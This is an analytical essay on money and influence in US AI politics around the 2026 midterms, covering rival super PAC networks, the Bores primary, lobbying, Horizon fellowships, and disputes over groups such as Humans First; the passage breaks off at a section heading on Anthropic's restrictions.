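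The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile Molly White compiled from FEC filings, puts the network's spending at $37.6 million in 50 races. A sister nonprofit, Build American AI, runs ads about legislation and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

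The Public First network wants binding safeguards on frontier AI and opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong rules. Its three super PACs had spent $23.3 million by October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Dario Amodei gave them $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million. Much of the rest came through the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors.

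Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two installments. The money can't be used for campaign ads, although newspapers widely assumed it would be. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had restricted its first gift to public education about AI, and Anthropic (2026) attached the same condition to the second. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked how the gift complied with a federal law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

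Anthropic's gifts could still help the network in elections. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as letting a nonprofit of this kind spend just under half its money on politics, so each Anthropic dollar spent on education lets the nonprofit spend almost a dollar from other donors on campaigns.

The progressive populists had less money and a narrower plan, which was mainly to attack candidates they associated with the industry. Guardrails Alliance started in June with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, told The New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. The other group, Tomorrow Together, drew on Democratic Party donors.

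### Why the totals differ

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from the safety camp and the progressive populists. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure of $250 million, but this includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

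The gap between $72 million and $80 million comes mostly from how the spending is counted. Gage uses Transformer's tracker and Stan uses White's. Both trackers rely on FEC filings, but the people who compile them have to decide which committees count as AI groups. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes its list as "curated." The figures differ even for single candidates. For Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, Transformer's tracker shows $3.2 million from the Leading the Future network and White's shows $5.2 million.

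In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but its super PACs' filings show $80.8 million. Pledges and gifts to Build American AI could account for the difference, but outsiders can't check either. Public First Action's claim to have raised $80 million by June is no easier to verify.

The federal totals also leave out state elections. Meta has its own committees for those, and two that had been dormant held $45 million and $20 million, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

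Filings don't always reveal who received the money. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation. A watchdog group says this breaks the disclosure rules, and the committees deny it.

### Money for both parties

Brockman and Andreessen do not seem to give mainly out of party loyalty. Both are major Trump donors, but the network they fund spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $18.8 million supporting Republicans. It spent nothing against Republicans, and all of the $8.2 million it spent against Democrats went to opposing Bores.

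The Public First network had spent $15.6 million on Democrats and $6.5 million on Republicans by October, but $13.2 million of the Democratic money went to Bores. Without him, the network spent $2.4 million on Democrats, well under half of what it spent on Republicans. Those figures don't fit Krishnan's picture of a safety lobby allied with the left.

Both networks have reason to work with both parties because a preemption law or a frontier safety law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has that many. Leading the Future also had a model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent heavily on both parties' candidates in 2024. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the AI groups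 as following the same strategy.

Stigler would have expected an industry to seek support from any politicians who can provide it. The safety camp's bipartisan spending also fits the values explanation, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has no reason to care which party prevents it.

### The Bores race

New York's 12th District covers much of Manhattan and is among the richest and most Democratic in the country, so the Democratic primary on June 23 would in effect choose its representative. Bores had been an engineer at the data analysis company Palantir and said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. His main opponents were Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy.

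Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Hochul weakened its reporting requirements and penalties, but it still attacked Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Ads against him cited the $100,000 spent supporting him in 2022 by a super PAC backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud. According to ArcaMax, one ad included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Bankman-Fried had also been the best-known donor in effective altruism.

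The attacks brought in money for Bores. Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million supporting him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million, which he said was a response to OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Some reports give a lower total of $21.3 million because they count only the two large networks.

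The people involved disagreed over what the fight was about. Schlossberg told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Bores called it "one ideology versus another." Brad Carson of Public First said his organization had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, and described the two sides as "philosophical movements" with wealthy supporters, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

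Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers, so the industry's $8 million helped defeat one supporter of AI regulation and elect another. Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way. That makes the $13.2 million a little hard to understand, unless it was meant to show other politicians that Public First would defend them.

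Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were sending legislators a signal. In his view, Leading the Future wanted them to know that they would become targets if they pushed AI rules without the industry, and Public First wanted them to know that they would have help.

It is unclear which signal got through. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted Bores to win, so he has reason to describe the attacks as a failure. But Lasher was already the favorite, and a super PAC funded by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, so it is hard to credit the result to Leading the Future.

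According to Encode AI, Carson also said that pressure from his side had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. In Utah the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, won his state Senate race.

### What the money won in November

After the Bores race, the large networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Another explanation is that donors get more for their money in a primary for a safe seat, where few people vote and the winner may stay in Congress for decades.

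The table, which follows Gage, gives the main results for the two large networks. D stands for Democrat and R for Republican.

| Network | Supported candidates who won | Supported candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) and many candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
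| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama), Scott Singer (R, Florida), Alex Mealer (R, Texas) |

Candidates' party affiliation predicted the results better than which network supported them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who had paid for their ads. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, but his victory is not good evidence that South Florida voters wanted lighter regulation of AI.

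Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. All five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, as did all six Tomorrow Together opposed. But both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten candidates in total, and nine were Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles.

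Combining AI and crypto spending makes the AI industry's losses look worse than they were. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and that $74.7 million of their money went to the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. White also notes that most of the races these groups entered were for safe seats. Spending small sums on near-certain winners gives a group a good success rate and goodwill from some members of Congress, but it doesn't show that the group can change an outcome.

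Local votes on data centers give clearer evidence of what voters thought, because each measure concerned only data centers. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures in ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a data center ban in the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed limits on companies seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

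Even so, 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because the measures came from places where people were already upset enough to put one on the ballot. The measures also concerned the land, water and electricity that data centers use, so the votes don't show whether residents think OpenAI should submit its models for testing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is looking ahead to 2028.

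### Lobbyists and officials

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to legislators and officials directly. In their federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million. The disclosures name the bills that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to give their position on them, so it is hard to tell what a company was lobbying for.

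Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can grant a waiver if it judges the interest too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks received one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger," and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

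Both accounts could be true. Sacks may have sold everything the ethics officials asked him to sell and still own stakes in many startups that would benefit from fewer state laws. His investments therefore predict his support for preemption quite well, but he might have opposed stricter rules without them, since he was a technology investor with libertarian views long before he had a government job.

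### Where interest predicts a position and where it doesn't

The tech right's positions broadly match its financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies that would have to comply with state AI laws, and its founders fund a campaign to override those laws.

Financial interests explain the donations of AI company employees less well. Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, raised money from staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI's president was funding the attacks on him.

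A rough calculation shows why self-interest is also a better explanation for some gifts than for others. Suppose a campaign raises the value of the companies it helps by 1%, an invented figure, and each donor is responsible for a share of that gain equal to their share of the cost. A donor makes money only if

value of the donor's holdings × 1% > total cost of the campaign

The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the donor's own gift, because a gift's cost and effect grow in proportion. For Leading the Future, whose super PACs raised $80.8 million, a donor would need about $8.1 billion in AI investments to break even. Andreessen Horowitz manages tens of billions of dollars, though its founders own only part of that. For Public First, which had spent $23.3 million, a donor would need about $2.3 billion. A founder of Anthropic might own that much of the company, but few of its researchers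 are likely to, and one of those researchers gave $999,900. If the campaign raised the value of AI investments by 10%, the break-even point would fall to $233 million, which some early employees might reach.

So belief is a more likely motive than profit for most of the researchers, though group loyalty is also possible. Four of the Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.1 million between June 8 and June 11, two weeks before the Bores primary. They may have decided separately, but it seems more likely that they were responding to the same appeal.

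A company that asks to be regulated is the hardest case to explain by incentives. In July 2026, Anthropic said transparency was no longer enough and called for independent evaluation of the most powerful models, civil penalties for unsafe practices, and a way for governments to slow or block a release that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

People who suspect regulatory capture argue that Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so the law would cost its rivals more. They add that an official process would help reassure business customers that its models are safe. The company also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips abroad, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Molly White told NPR that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026).

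Anthropic (2026) had already answered this in February, when it announced its first gift, saying that good policy would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also said that transparency rules should spare smaller developers, as SB 53 does, but OpenAI and Google would still have to follow them.

The power to block a release is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would first affect the company with the most dangerous model. In the spring of 2026 that was arguably Anthropic, which had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected cyber defenders because it was so good at finding software flaws. A company that holds back a product has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. But it has that reason only because it chose to hold the product back, which the capture theory has more trouble explaining.

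The two networks are also closer on policy than their $21 million of ads about one assemblyman suggest. Vlasto says Leading the Future isn't against state laws and points to its support for the final RAISE Act. Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." Both groups want protections for children. Their financial backers have enough common ground to negotiate.

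### Does the money follow agreement?

A politician who benefits from AI money and votes the way the donors wanted may have planned to vote that way anyway. Super PACs look for candidates who already agree with them, because supporting those candidates costs less than winning over opponents. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that many of the candidates the AI groups helped in the Texas primaries had already expressed support for the technology on their campaign sites. Donations would therefore correlate strongly with votes even if no candidate had changed position.

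Money can still change policy in that case. American Mission paid for nearly half of the ads supporting Chris Gober, who won a crowded Republican primary in Texas. If a less enthusiastic Republican would otherwise have won the seat, Leading the Future has gained a vote in Congress without persuading anyone on AI. In many races even this effect is uncertain, because the groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Fox News reported that Leading the Future promised to help three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement.

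Better evidence of influence would be a legislator who changed position after receiving campaign help, when neither new facts nor pressure from voters explained the change. Several such cases, compared with similar legislators who received none, would be fairly convincing. It is too early to look for such changes after the 2026 spending because the new Congress hasn't met yet.

Campaign money may have its largest effect on legislators it isn't spent for or against. A state legislator who drops an AI bill after watching $8 million of ads against Bores receives no donation and appears in no FEC filing. News coverage would include a legislator like Fiefia, who kept his bill going and won, but miss one who quietly gave up.

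## Fellowships, funders and friendships

Most members of Congress have one aide who handles AI along with several other subjects. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Members therefore rely on committee staff, think tanks, old friends, and fellows paid by someone else. The safety camp, the tech right and the MAGA populists all have networks that supply such people, and each tends to regard the others' networks as infiltration.

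People in a network may agree because those who already shared a view joined it (selection), or because joining changed their minds (influence). A donor can affect policy either way. A fellow who persuades a senator is an example of influence. A donor who pays for ten experts worried about AI, when nobody pays for ten unworried ones, changes the advice senators hear through selection, without changing anyone's mind.

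### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the best-known supplier of AI staff in Washington. Its fellowship gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, introduces them to offices that want help, and pays them to work there for a year or two. Its director and co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy was the think tank's main funder, and it also incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

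Politico published an investigation of these ties in October 2023, which Lazzaro (2023) summarized for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main partners, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

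Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms." Blumenthal's licensing plan fits that concern poorly because it would have bound the largest developers first, though it might also have kept out their rivals.

Zwetsloot replied a month later, in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their host offices chose what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted a particular policy outcome. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies because of what they had seen there. His reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows instructions, but it doesn't fully answer a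 worry about selection, because a donor can fund people who already have the outlook it wants without instructing them.

Horizon has grown since then. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's own review of 2025, which counted more than 150 people its programs had helped move into technology policy over three years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Even if each worked for a different member, these 15 fellows would have reached only about 3% of the 535 members of Congress. But the 2023 placements show that a few fellows can be enough if they work for the senators who are writing AI bills.

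Horizon's money comes from more sources than it used to, but the original donors of much of it are hard to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million (47%) came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on other people's donations. Those donors may or may not have ties to Moskovitz.

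Horizon is no longer the only route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces a group of AI safety policy fellows, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a summer program in Washington.

The complaint about the network has almost reversed. In 2023 critics said it might protect technology companies from regulation. By September 2026, Trump officials were saying it wanted too much, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, so the officials' suspicion has some basis. But Horizon's fellows are not a sample of effective altruists. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the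 fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The ties are personal as well as financial. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. A reader weighing Open Philanthropy's advice on AI policy would want to know this, though it doesn't make the organization's grants a favor to Anthropic.

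The most direct claim of influence comes from someone inside the network, Jason Matheny, who founded the Georgetown think tank, once sat on Horizon's advisory board and now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research organization. In October 2023 he told RAND staff at an internal meeting that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, presumably Biden's order on AI. His staff would have liked to hear that their work mattered, and officials can be "informed" by a report that merely supports what they had already decided to do.

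### What the $1 billion paid for

Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt when he described public distrust of AI as the product of a $1 billion campaign. Weiss-Blatt studies technology and culture and has mapped hundreds of groups worried about AI. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traced much of the groups' money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

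Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. These include technical research, some of it at universities and AI companies, such as work to understand neural networks. So even if the total is right, it doesn't measure spending on publicity.

The total itself remains unconfirmed. The grants that reporters mention most often are much smaller:

| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
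|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2022–2024 | $30.1 million | All 11 funders |
| OpenAI, committed in 2017 | $30 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety, November 2022 to early 2024 | More than $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy |

These add up to about $71 million, or 7% of $1 billion, even if all of Horizon's money counts as effective altruist money. That doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt, whose map contains hundreds of other groups. Checking the claim would require a list of every grant and a rule for which ones to include. The total would depend heavily on that rule. The OpenAI grant, for example, helped build a company whose president now funds the safety camp's opponents.

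The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, gives a far larger estimate of the movement's spending, $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). But it counts more broadly, including left-of-center political causes as well as nonprofit grants and lobbying.

Weiss-Blatt concludes from her map that the movement is "top down." Matthew Adelstein thinks the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister." The map can't show who is right, because two groups with the same donor may be coordinating, or may each have applied to the obvious funder.

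### Investors in the White House

The tech right's network depends more on old business ties than on fellowships. Sacks and Elon Musk worked with the investor Peter Thiel at PayPal. Michael Kratsios was chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, served in the first Trump administration, went to the data company Scale AI, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and had helped Musk after Musk bought Twitter. JD Vance worked at an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and Thiel later spent $15 million to help elect him to the Senate.

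The network also meets regularly in public on *All-In*, a podcast about business and politics that Sacks hosts with three other investors. Trump was a guest during the 2024 campaign, and in July 2025 he presented his AI Action Plan at a Washington event that the podcast co-hosted. Horizon has never had that kind of access to a president. But outsiders can count Horizon's placements because it runs a formal program with named fellows, whereas nobody publishes a list of people who got government jobs through friends.

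*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit the industry. There is little doubt that he steered policy, since that was his job. Trump wanted someone who favored fast development and found Sacks among people who already did, so it seems less likely that Sacks's friends changed his views.

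Friends in this network can still disagree about AI. Musk and Sacks had known each other for more than two decades when Musk endorsed SB 1047, which most of their circle opposed. Musk also broke with Trump within days of leaving the government in May 2025, though over the budget rather than AI.

Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (South China Morning Post, 2026). His appointment had caused a controversy on the right because he supported skilled immigration, as *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) recalls. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that he planned to start an outside institution for AI policy. He had previously complained about the influence of such groups, so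 his plan perhaps suggests that he thought they were effective.

Sacks had moved to an advisory position by the summer. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* notes that the administration had meanwhile begun to intervene more, for example by putting export controls on models it considered dangerous. This would fit with Sacks and Krishnan having held back stricter policies, but AI systems also became much better at hacking that year, which gave officials a new reason to act. The two men may even have stepped back because they were already losing the argument.

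People also move between AI companies and the federal office that tests their models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the office's head of safety in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation in July 2026, after three months in the job, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*.

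An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a motive to treat it gently, but some evidence suggests that Horizon fellows do not usually go on to work for AI companies. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge is recommending Horizon to donors, so it has reason to choose a flattering figure.

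### The populist networks

Steve Bannon's *War Room* plays roughly the same role among MAGA populists as *All-In* does among the tech right. It gave an audience to Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who became its main voice on AI. Many of the organizers around him know one another from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. They include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Amy Kremer, who founded several pro-Trump groups. Kremer also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but she took no part in the attack.

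Religious and family groups overlap with this circle. The Institute for Family Studies supplies it with polls and policy memos. Spitfire News reported that Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, a county Republican official who had volunteered at an anti-abortion pregnancy center, joined Allen when he went to the Florida capitol to support Ron DeSantis's AI bill.

Selection is again the better explanation for most of these people. Kremer says that the "Big Tech billionaires" building dangerous AI also banned Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID. Someone who already believed in 2021 that these billionaires were silencing people didn't need much persuading in 2026 that their AI was dangerous.

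The populists also have allies well outside their own circle. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration on AI as Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications called AI the only issue on which the four were "fighting for the same thing."

### Is Humans First a front?

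Kremer now chairs Humans First, which describes itself as a grassroots conservative group but which critics call a front for the left. Staff at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, started it. Allen began discussing the idea with the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center gave it a loan. At Steinhauser's suggestion, they recruited Kremer to lead its conservative half, while a progressive organizer led the other.

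In March, Humans First held a meeting in a New York church hall. One of the organizers came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, Humans First dropped its left-wing half and became a conservative organization. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways." Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, thinks the accusations about effective altruism also played a significant part in the change. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the organization.

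The rebranding didn't stop the attacks. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by the effective altruist left and disguised for conservatives. In the conservative Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien says Humans First used a leftist network to set up its protests. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) reports that Kremer has worked with people outside her party, including Brad Carson of Public First.

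Kremer denies taking any money from Moskovitz and says she had not heard of effective altruism until 2026. She also says he hadn't given to the center for several years, and that Humans First was separate from it by the time she joined. Her spokesman, Chris Barron, said in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* that liberals were welcome at the protests because MAGA had grown by converting people.

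Part of her answer is weak because Open Philanthropy's grants to the center continued until at least 2023, not very long before the center's loan to Humans First. Humans First has not repaid the loan, and Kremer won't disclose its size.

But starting a group does not mean controlling it. Since April, Humans First has hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and made data centers its main target. The focus on data centers comes more from the Tea Party than from the center, which is best known for technical research. In May, Humans First published a letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which is closer to what safety advocates want. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon. He had been attacking AI companies long before Humans First existed, so the center is unlikely to have given him the idea.

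Humans First's critics have connections too, which are probably relevant to readers who want to know who paid for the group. Schachtel is a policy adviser to the advocacy group Innovation Council Action. Logan Dobson claimed, apparently wrongly, that photos of Humans First protesters were AI-generated. He works for Targeted Victory, a firm co-founded by Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future.

At a July protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people opposing a data center, from both parties and neither. Few knew more about Humans First than its name. The local organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned that day that Kremer had helped plan the January 6 rally. The protesters were clearly genuine and angry about something in their own town. But some progressives had written to Spaziani beforehand, worried about the group's politics. They could judge whether to march with it only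 because they had found out who ran it.

Humans First may have little influence on Trump. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any access to the White House. The source may have wanted to make the group look unimportant, but Humans First offered no evidence of access in reply and only expressed confidence that Trump would listen to his base.

### Has a fellow changed a legislator's position?

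Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is the most suggestive case. While a Horizon fellow worked in his office, Banks wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Many effective altruists favor limits on chip exports, so the bill suited the network that paid for the fellow.

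The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Banks had been a China hawk since his years in the House, so he may have wanted a technically trained fellow because he already planned to work on chips. The fellow may still have improved the bill or made it stricter, but no public evidence shows this.

The order of events can help show whether an AI expert prompted a lawmaker's interest in safety. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would require them to keep the ability to shut down their models. He advertised for an AI fellow in October, so an AI expert working in his office next year will be a result of his interest in safety, not its cause.

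Drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow worked on it, or a colleague's account of a senator changing her mind, would be better evidence of fellows' influence than a list of placements. Researchers could also compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one but missed out because there weren't enough. Both groups wanted help, so a later difference in their votes would be easier to attribute to the fellows.

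Even that comparison would struggle with such small numbers. The formula for the size of the party-label experiment also gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size can reliably detect:

d = √(2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 15 offices in each group (n) and about half of all the offices supporting a bill (p), d is 51 points. A fellowship would have to raise support from about 25% to 76% before researchers could expect to notice. A program that moved one office in ten would be well worth a donor's money, but researchers could not expect to detect its effect in the votes.

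Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, changed his position more clearly, and in the opposite direction. In 2023 he said that frontier AI had him "freaked out." A year later he told Politico that before legislating he would need to know what specific threat Congress was trying to stop. In between, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others told lawmakers that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The lobbying may have persuaded him, but Lieu has a computer science degree and had spent the year studying AI policy, so he may have reached that view on his own.

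### Scarce expertise and undisclosed ties

The case for outside fellows begins with Congress's limited expertise. Zwetsloot argues that government can't leave companies to govern AI, and needs people who understand the technology well enough to check what companies tell it. Such people can earn far more elsewhere. In 2023 most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates made $70,000. A Rutgers jobs page advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 for the 2027 class.

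If Congress banned these fellowships and did nothing else, members would still need someone to explain frontier models to them, and many would ask a lobbyist. The majority party hires most committee staff, so the Democrats, who won the House in November, will choose most of its few AI experts from January. A Republican such as Moran will need to find his own. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are no long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts. Moran's plan to recruit one directly is a small step in that direction.

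Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects that fellows work on policies in which their funders have an interest. "That is a conflict of interest," he told the Washington Examiner. Stretton describes the fellows as the AI industry's staffers, which fits someone who has just left OpenAI better than someone paid by a foundation. But Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, which blurs that distinction.

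Federal law lets nonprofits pay these salaries, but a legal arrangement can still mislead people who don't know about it. A senator who knows that a donor worried about AI pays her adviser can ask a skeptic for a second opinion, but a colleague who receives the same advice in a memo from her office may not know to do so. The advice may be excellent, and Horizon's donors may never have spoken to the adviser, but the colleague should be the one to decide how much the funding matters.

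Some people in the safety network accept this argument when it applies to their own side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized Public First Action for hiding its donors while accusing opponents of trying to buy the election. Transformer depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, which suggests that a grant from the network doesn't always buy agreement with its allies.

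Financial ties are the easiest to disclose. Humans First could publish the size of its loan, and congressional offices could name the funder of every fellow they host. It is less clear what Sacks and Musk could disclose about their friendship, which began at PayPal.

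## Two test cases: the Anthropic dispute and the 2026 calls to slow down

Two conflicts in 2026 forced people to choose between their party, their interests and their stated beliefs. In the first, Anthropic lost its military business because it insisted on two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. In the second, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, Trump called the danger a hoax, and Republicans in Congress had to decide whether to agree with him.

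### Anthropic's two restrictions

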